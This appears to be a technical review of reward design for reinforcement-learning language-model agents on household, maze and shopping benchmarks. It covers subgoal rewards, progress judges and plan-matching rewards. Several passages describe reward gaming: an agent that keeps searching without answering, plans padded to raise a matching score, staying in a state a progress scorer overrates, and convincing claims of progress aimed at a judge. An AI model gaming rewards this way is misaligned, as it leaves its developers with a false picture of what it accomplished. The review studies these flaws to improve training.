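The question rewards add up to 1 point, less than 5% of what a successful attempt earns in this example. A small reward can therefore matter a lot if it goes to a skill that nothing else rewards directly. But the question rewards may not explain the whole gain of 55 points, because Llama-3's subgoals also differed from the programmed ones. In Ramrakhya and colleagues' example, the language model's list begins with a search for all the cups, while the programmed list begins at the right cup. Training an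 agent on the programmed subgoals plus the question rewards would separate the two effects. The paper reports no repeated training runs, but 55 points is far more than the 9 to 13 points that separated identical runs in ALFWorld.

A list can also leave out the last step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who developed DARS, tested their progress rewards on Search-R1, in which a language model answers questions using a search tool. The agent eventually searched repeatedly without answering when it got additional rewards only for progress towards an answer, and it stopped searching when the additional rewards only encouraged it to commit to an answer. With both kinds of reward, it answered 41.6% of held-out questions correctly, compared with 39.5% for GiGPO without these rewards. Search-R1 isn't a household task, but the results show that a language-model agent can learn to keep making progress without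 ever finishing.

### How the number of questions was kept down

An agent that earned a reward for every relevant question could keep asking instead of fetching the cup. Ramrakhya and colleagues prevent this by capping the question rewards at a total of 1 and deducting 0.05 for each question beyond the budget, which is normally *K*. Including the deduction of 0.01 per step, the total penalty for an unnecessary question is 0.06, so an agent would have to ask 17 of them to lose what it had earned for the useful ones. Discounting also discourages extra questions somewhat, since with their discount factor of 0.99, ten extra turns reduce the value of a completion bonus of 10 by about 1.

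The pressure to ask only necessary questions was too weak, and the agent still asked about two and a half times the minimum number. An agent trained by imitation on about 40,000 generated demonstrations asked fewer, 1.5 times the minimum in unseen scenes and 0.8 times on unseen tasks, but it completed only 48.2% of tasks in the unseen scenes and 34.1% of the unseen tasks.

Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained agents with budgets of one, two and four questions above the minimum. Agents with larger budgets completed more tasks but asked more questions, so a designer can set the budget to favor either fewer questions or more completed tasks.

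### Conditions that a language model leaves out

Chen and colleagues extract the subgoals for ERA's household tasks by rule from the PDDL conditions that define completion. The resulting list includes every condition of the task, but it can omit a skill, such as searching, that isn't a condition. A list written by a language model can omit conditions too.

In *Generate-then-Rank*, Lei and Liang (2026) measured how accurately language models turn household instructions into conditions that a program can check. The instruction "wash dishes with dishwasher" has five conditions: the dishwasher is closed and switched on, and the plate, the cup and the dish soap are in it. Their trained model's first answer left out the soap. The list was correctly formatted, so a program that checked only the format would have accepted it.

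Each list gets an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect list and falls with every missing or unnecessary condition. The list without the soap scores 0.89. On a test set of 68 instructions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.26 overall before fine-tuning on 274 examples and 0.72 after. The score rose to 0.74 when the model generated several lists and was trained further to choose among them. Relations between objects, such as the cup being in the dishwasher, were the hardest part. One version of the system got them exactly right for only 38 of the 68 instructions.

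The low score before fine-tuning may understate how well the models write subgoals, because the benchmark counts an intermediate step such as opening the dishwasher as an error, though it could be a sensible subgoal. Newer models may also do better. Lei and Liang did not train any agents on these lists, so their results show how often the lists are wrong but not how much the errors would harm training.

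The harm from leaving the soap off the list depends on how the designer uses the list. If it only determines the subgoal rewards, the agent can still learn to add the soap from the completion bonus. If it also determines when the task is complete, the episode ends in success as soon as the other four conditions are true. The agent then gets the full bonus without adding the soap, so the reward doesn't train it to do so. The designer can avoid this by using a separate check for completion.

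A language model may also write subgoals that refer to objects that aren't there. In *HIPIF* (2026), an agent writes its own subgoals as it works, without expert examples, and gets a penalty for any that name an object or piece of furniture absent from the environment. In successful attempts, it also gets a penalty for a subgoal that ends with a message such as "Nothing happens". These checks can catch invented objects, but they can't detect when the list leaves out something the task needs, such as dish soap.

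### Subgoals in the wrong order

Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, tested subgoals from language models in four simple mazes. The policies were small networks with two layers of 128 units, not language models, and they learned from 1,000 recorded attempts per maze without making any of their own. A language model divided each maze into numbered stages and assigned every cell to one of them. The policy then received potential-based rewards with the score

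$$\Phi = -\frac{t}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{k}$$

where *t* is the current step, *T* is the step limit and *k* is the number of the current stage. The score falls as time passes and rises when the agent reaches a later stage.

The stages contained mistakes. In PointMaze-Medium, the more complex of the two continuous-movement mazes, the list printed for the default model, ChatGPT 5.0, has four stages, and the third is a dead end that the direct route skips. At step 100 of 500, the score is −0.100 in the second stage, −0.067 in the dead end and −0.050 in the fourth stage. The agent therefore gains about 0.033 by entering the dead end and loses it when it returns to the second stage. If it could keep the reward, as in ERA, the detour would leave it permanently better off.

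Some mistakes do not lead the agent the wrong way. Another list puts the same dead end before the central corridor, although the agent can only reach the dead end through that corridor. Entering the dead end then lowers the score, so this mistake discourages the detour.

With a list of stages from ChatGPT 5.0, the default model, the policy reached the goal of PointMaze-Medium in 55% of 100 trials, compared with 17% for the same learning algorithm without stages. But the recorded attempts it learned from had succeeded 51% of the time, and a policy that imitated those attempts using the same stages reached 58%. Gu and colleagues also tried lists from Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max, and conclude that their method still works well when the order of the stages is partly wrong. They report no run with a corrected list, so it is unclear how much the mistakes affected the success rate. They also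 note that their method cannot correct a bad subgoal during training.

A list can also impose an order where none exists. In the simulated shop WebShop, a purchase's price requirement doesn't depend on the product's size or scent. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues put all the requirements into a single chain, the completion rate of their 1.5B agent fell from 63.2% to 49.0%. In a chain, one early mistake reduces the credit for all later progress, even progress unrelated to the mistake. Tasks in ALFWorld suit a chain better, because the agent usually has to find an object before cleaning it and clean it before putting it away. But if a task involves an apple and a pear, it may not matter which the agent handles first.

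### Mistakes in judging progress

Even with a perfect list, something has to check whether the agent has reached each subgoal. A simulator can look up whether the apple is clean, but a system that works from images or written records has to estimate this.

*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress with CLIP, the image-and-text model that Di Palo and colleagues used to detect subgoals. Its progress score rises as the camera image becomes more similar to a description of the goal, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", and less similar to the first image of the episode. Scoring an image takes about five milliseconds, so the score is available at every step.

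The researchers tested the score on six successful robot episodes, using images from the start, one third of the way through, two thirds of the way through and the end. The score rose from the first image to the last in all six episodes. Between neighbouring images, it rose in 13 of 18 cases, and it rose every time in only two episodes. Coin tosses would give 13 or more rises out of 18 about 5% of the time. The score therefore detects a finished task better than a single step towards it, but a subgoal reward has to detect single steps.

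Small objects were a particular problem. In one task, the robot had to insert a peg that was only about seven pixels long in the image CLIP received. Household robots could have similar difficulty with a key or a teaspoon.

Having a vision-language model describe each image first did not help. The best versions were correct in 12 of 18 cases and took about two seconds per image. Some descriptions included progress that had not happened, such as a "partially inserted" peg that was still lying on the table. When the prompt allowed the model to answer "No actions completed" if it was unsure, it gave that answer for every image, and the score never rose.

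Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues also trained robots with the CLIP score and found that they learned faster and succeeded more often. But these robots were controlled by ordinary PPO policies, not language models. They also received a hand-written dense reward, so the results don't show that the CLIP score would be accurate enough by itself. The formula also gives a bonus for every step on which the score is high, so the agent can collect more reward by staying in an unfinished state that CLIP overrates.

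DARS judges progress from written records. Its small judge, a model with eight billion parameters, learned from a larger one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Step rewards based on the two models' judgements had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.86 when the larger model judged the same attempts twice. ALFWorld agents trained with the two judges reached similar completion rates, 92.2% with the small judge and 89.1% with the large one. The small judge is evidently a good substitute, but the judges' agreement doesn't show that either is correct, because both could make the same mistakes.

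If a judge reads the agent's own words, training could also favour convincing claims of progress over progress itself. Ask-to-Act avoids this risk by limiting the agent's questions to three templates. This let Ramrakhya and colleagues calculate all the answers and rewards before training, so the agent could not influence the language model with its wording.

### Information that a real home doesn't provide

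Llama-3 could write useful subgoals for Ask-to-Act because it was given the object the user wanted and the location of everything in the house. Ramrakhya and colleagues did not measure how accurate its subgoals and question lists were, or test what happens when it is given less information. In a related experiment, they used GPT-4o as the agent. With a complete written description of the house and a few examples, it completed 96.2% of tasks in unseen scenes. This fell to 61.8% when the description covered only what the robot had seen so far. Part of the drop comes from having to search the house, which Llama-3 doesn't have to do to write subgoals. But if its list of objects left out some of the cups, for example, Llama-3 could also miss a question that the agent needs to ask.

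The trained agent doesn't need the hidden information, since it works from camera images and the user's answers. A developer can therefore train it in simulation and move it to a real home, although Ramrakhya and colleagues did not test this. Continuing the training there would be harder because, although the user knows which cup is the right one, no program has a full inventory of the kitchen to work out the best questions from. Ramrakhya and colleagues also expect language models to give less accurate rewards when the agent can ask any question, and they leave open how accurate the rewards have to be.

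## Can agreement with an expert's plan replace rewards for reaching subgoals?

A model can learn to finish more household tasks when its only reward is for writing plans that agree with an expert's. In three systems tested on EmbodiedBench, this reward raised completion rates by 13 to 15 percentage points over what the models had reached by imitation, and training needed no simulator. But because the reward measures resemblance to the expert's plan, a plan that would work can score zero and one that would fail can score close to the maximum.

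### Scoring a plan without carrying it out

Training starts from recordings of an expert completing tasks. A program turns a recording of eight actions into several examples, one for each point in the task. Each example contains the instruction, the camera image at that point and the expert's actions so far. From these, the model predicts all the remaining actions. A program compares the predicted actions with what the expert did next to calculate a reward, and GRPO compares the rewards of several predictions for the same example.

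The simulator never carries out these actions, so the program can't check whether the apple ended up in the fridge. But ERA's subgoal rewards depend on the state of the simulated house, not on how the agent reached it.

Wu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Reasoning for Embodied Planning*, count how many actions match the expert's from the start of the list up to the first difference. If *n* of the expert's *k* actions match, the reward is

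$$R_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{n(n+1)}{k(k+1)}$$

Largely the same team kept this formula for a later system, ORBIT, which Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) present in *On-Policy Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Offline Reward for Multi-Step Embodied Planning*. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RoboGPT-R1*, instead use the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of actions that appears in both plans in the same order, with gaps allowed. If it contains *m* actions, the reward is

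$$R_{\text{LCS}} = \frac{m}{k}$$

Suppose the task is to put an apple and a pear on the table. The expert finds the apple, picks it up, finds the table and puts the apple down, then does the same with the pear. The table below shows how five plans score under both rules. Its last column shows what each plan would earn in a simulator with ERA's rewards (4 for completing the task, 1 for each fruit on the table and −0.5 for an invalid action) if the agent followed the plan exactly.

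| Plan | Completes the task | Prefix | LCS | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the expert's | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6 |
| Pear first, then apple | yes | 0 | 0.50 | 6 |
| Goes to the fridge, then follows the expert's plan | yes | 0 | 1.00 | 6 |
| Expert's plan without picking up the apple | no | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| Expert's plan without the last action | no | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1 |

A plan that moves the pear first is as good as one that moves the apple first, but the prefix rule gives it no reward because its first action differs from the expert's. The plan that leaves the pear in the robot's gripper gets 0.78. The LCS rule tolerates a harmless detour, but also a missing action that everything afterwards depends on. An agent that doesn't pick up the apple has nothing to put down, yet its plan loses only an eighth of the reward.

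### The three systems

All three systems first learn by imitation and then train with GRPO. Besides the reward for matching the plan, they give a smaller one for format. The model has to describe the image, reflect on the task, write a plan in words and list its actions by number and name. The reward is higher if the numbers match the names.

EB-ALFRED has six groups of 50 tasks, but ORBIT's published results leave out the group of long tasks. So the table also gives averages over the other five groups.

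| | Reinforced Reasoning | RoboGPT-R1 | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Examples for imitation | over 4,000 | over 5,000 | 8,839 |
| Examples for reinforcement learning | 43,898 | over 45,000 | 43,898 |
| Maximum reward for the plan | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Maximum reward for format | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| After imitation | 21.0% (six groups) | 42.0% (six groups) | 57.3% (five groups) |
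| After reinforcement learning | 35.6% (six groups) | 55.3% (six groups) | 72.4% (five groups) |
| Final result on the same five groups | 41.6% | 56.4% | 72.4% |
| Final result on long tasks | 6% | 50% | not reported |

Reinforced Reasoning took its imitation examples from a larger model, Gemini-2.0-flash, solving household tasks. Liu and colleagues cleaned up this data for RoboGPT-R1 and added over 1,000 examples of other kinds, such as mathematics problems. For ORBIT, Wu and colleagues collected a new set of successful attempts by a larger model. All three papers take their expert plans for reinforcement learning from ALFRED, although RoboGPT-R1 also reuses its imitation examples at this stage.

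ORBIT and Reinforced Reasoning use the same base model, matching formula and number of expert plans, yet their final results differ by 31 points. Most of that gap already existed after imitation. Reinforcement learning then added about 15 points to each.

The ALFRED plans use different action names from the EB-ALFRED test. For example, the plans have a single action for cleaning an object, whereas the agent in EB-ALFRED has to put the object in the sink and turn the tap on and off. The models therefore can't have improved just by memorizing the wording of the expert's plans.

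### How much a partial match earns

Neither rule includes a separate bonus for completing the task. The prefix rule gives later actions more weight, so in an eight-action plan the first match adds 0.03 and the last adds 0.22. If only the final action of a *k*-action plan is missing, the score is (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1), which is 0.60 for four actions, 0.78 for eight and 0.90 for 20. The last action therefore matters less in longer plans. Under the LCS rule, each match in an eight-action plan adds 0.125. With ERA's rewards, by comparison, putting the second fruit on the table earns 5 of the 6 points.

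A model can therefore score well for the early steps of a plan that never completes the task. But it has no incentive to stop early, because adding steps never lowers either matching score. The weakness of the prefix rule is that steps after the first mismatch don't affect the score, so a plan that goes on to complete the task by another route gets the same score as one that repeats a useless action.

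The LCS rule has a different weakness, which is that a model can earn more by padding its plan. Liu and colleagues criticize simpler matching rules because writing more actions raises the reward, as some will probably overlap with the expert's. Their own formula has the same flaw because it divides by the length of the expert's plan, not the model's. In the fruit example, a 12-action plan that moves the pear, then the apple, then the pear again contains the expert's whole plan and scores 1.00. RoboGPT-R1's completion rate rose during training, so such padding evidently didn't become dominant. In Reinforced Reasoning, Wu and colleagues deduct 0.25 for extra actions, but only when the expert has a single action left.

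ORBIT also makes less use of partial matches than its formula suggests. The model writes eight plans for each example, and the program discards the group if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of them earn the full reward, so every remaining group contains at least one perfect match. If all eight plans match the expert only halfway, the model learns nothing from them, even though a dense reward should help most in this case. The filter probably removes many examples from the start of long tasks, where a perfect match is least likely.

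### Comparisons of matching rules

Liu and colleagues trained the same 3B model with each of three matching rules, keeping the data, format reward and number of updates fixed.

| Reward for the plan | All six groups | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 42.0% | 26% |
| Same action at the same position | 43.7% | 20% |
| Prefix | 48.3% | 34% |
| LCS | 55.3% | 50% |

The LCS rule did best, and its lead over the prefix rule was largest on long tasks. This fits Liu and colleagues' objection that, under prefix matching, one early difference removes the credit for everything after it. But the overall lead is 21 of 300 tasks, or about 1.7 standard errors, and the lead on long tasks is eight of 50. The table gives one result per rule, so a repeat could narrow the gap.

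For ORBIT, Wu and colleagues conclude that the simple prefix rule beats more complex ones. They compared it with a version that gives every matching action equal weight, and with two rules that measure how similar the plans are using a language model's numerical representations of them. They did not test the LCS rule, so the two papers don't contradict each other. They also found that the format reward alone brought no meaningful gain, but the matching reward worked less well without it.

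### Reward or more imitation?

Reinforcement learning gives the model tens of thousands of new expert plans, which could help even without a reward. Wu and colleagues tested this by training a second model to imitate the same plans directly. It completed 66.8% of tasks, compared with 57.3% after the first round of imitation and 72.4% for ORBIT. More imitation accounts for 9.5 points of ORBIT's 15.1-point gain over the first round, and the reward accounts for the other 5.6.

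ORBIT's advantage over imitation was greatest on basic tasks, where it completed 86% and the imitating model completed 71%. On the other four groups of tasks, ORBIT averaged 69% and the imitating model about 66%. The expert plans cover only basic tasks, so the reward helped most on tasks like those it was calculated from.

Another experiment suggests that partial credit contributes little. In one version, the model wrote only its next action, so it presumably received the full reward for a match and none otherwise. Reinforcement learning still raised its completion rate from 49.6% to 69.7%, close to the 72.4% of the model that wrote whole plans.

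RoboGPT-R1's results also suggest that new plans matter. When Liu and colleagues applied their reward only to examples the model had already imitated, the completion rate rose by just 2.3 points, from 42.0% to 44.3%.

### Did ORBIT beat the best online method?

Wu and colleagues compare ORBIT's 72.4% with 67.2% for the best method that trains in a simulator. They attribute the 67.2% to "ERA-7B" and cite the ERA paper, but the agent Chen and colleagues describe there has three billion parameters and completed 65.2% of tasks. Both averages cover the same five groups of tasks, so the choice of groups doesn't explain the difference. Wu and colleagues don't say where the 7B result comes from. Their table also gives ERA-7B a score on EB-Habitat, a benchmark that isn't part of ERA's reported evaluation, so someone probably ran additional tests.

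| Groups of tasks | ERA-3B | ERA-7B, as reported for ORBIT | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, complex and visual | 68.7% | 71.3% | 80.0% |
| Common-sense and spatial | 60.0% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| All five | 65.2% | 67.2% | 72.4% |

ORBIT's whole lead comes from the first three groups. It only ties with the 7B agent on common-sense and spatial tasks, which Chen and colleagues kept out of ERA's training, even though ORBIT's imitation stage included instructions from all the groups. ORBIT's imitation examples also came from attempts at EB-ALFRED's own tasks, and Wu and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test tasks separate. If they didn't, ORBIT's results partly measure memorization of those tasks.

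The 5.2-point lead could also be due to chance, since it amounts to 13 of 250 tasks. However, ORBIT's own result was stable, averaging 72.9% over five training runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

Wu and colleagues report that training takes 8 to 10 hours with ORBIT and 36 to 40 hours with online reinforcement learning, because each update takes about 2 minutes instead of 12 to 15. They don't specify which online system they timed. ORBIT ran on eight GPUs, so it used 64 to 80 GPU-hours. ERA used about 24, although for a smaller model. Leaving out the simulator clearly makes each update faster, but it doesn't follow that ORBIT needs a quarter as much compute as ERA.

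### Flawed expert plans

Wu and colleagues tested how much ORBIT depends on good plans by inserting irrelevant actions and pointless walks back and forth into some of them.

| Expert plans used | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| All, undamaged | 72.4% |
| All, 10% damaged | 69.6% |
| All, 20% damaged | 64.0% |
| Random half, undamaged | 68.4% |
| Random fifth, undamaged | 65.2% |

They call the method robust, which is fair when 10% of the plans are damaged. At 20%, the model loses 8.4 of the 15.1 points it had gained from reinforcement learning, and it does slightly worse than a model trained on just a fifth of the plans, all undamaged. The damaged plans therefore seem to do harm, and a developer who could identify them would probably do better to discard them. The test also doesn't cover the problem in the fruit example, where the expert's plan is fine but another plan is equally good.

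Wu and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for that case. Let δ be the largest difference, over all possible plans, between the matching reward and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let β be the strength of GRPO's penalty for moving away from the model's reference version. The best policies under the two rewards then differ by at most

$$\text{distance} \le \sqrt{\delta/\beta}$$

Here the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of plans, so it can never exceed 1. In the fruit example, the plan that starts with the pear succeeds but has a matching reward of zero, so δ is 1. The bound then restricts the distance further only if β is greater than 1, and ORBIT's training settings list the penalty's coefficient as 0. The argument therefore does not show that the trained model will be close to one that learned from success.

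### When a step fails

During testing, the agent does act in the simulator. ORBIT's agent carries out its list of actions until the task is complete or something goes wrong. If something goes wrong, it uses the new image and the simulator's message to write another list. Training with the matching reward gives it little practice at responding to the results of its own actions, because the earlier actions in each example are the expert's. Liu and colleagues mention adding some unsuccessful exploratory attempts to RoboGPT-R1's data, and they chose the LCS rule partly so that a model could earn credit for recovering from an early mistake. But without a simulator, the program can't check whether the agent could still carry out the later actions after that mistake.

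One of ORBIT's published examples shows that an agent can recover from a failed plan by luck. The agent has to move a ball to the sofa in EB-Habitat, where it must search for objects. It goes to the TV stand and tries to pick up the ball, but the ball isn't there. It writes a new plan and repeats the same two actions. Its third plan begins with "navigate to the floor", which isn't an available action, but the number beside it belongs to "navigate to the table 1". The simulator uses the number to select the action, the ball happens to be on that table, and the agent completes the task.

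Like the plans from LLaRP's planner, expert plans that go straight to each object contain no examples of searching. EB-ALFRED's "find" action largely hides this gap. On EB-Habitat, Wu and colleagues report 22.4% for ORBIT and 14.0% for the untrained model. Even this gain may not reflect ORBIT's performance, because the scores reported for ORBIT on all five groups are identical to those published for Reinforced Reasoning, a much weaker model on EB-ALFRED. The team may have reused the earlier measurements.

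Wu and colleagues suggest combining plan matching with occasional feedback from the environment. The agent could then get credit for finding the ball after a failed attempt, even if the expert never had to look for it.
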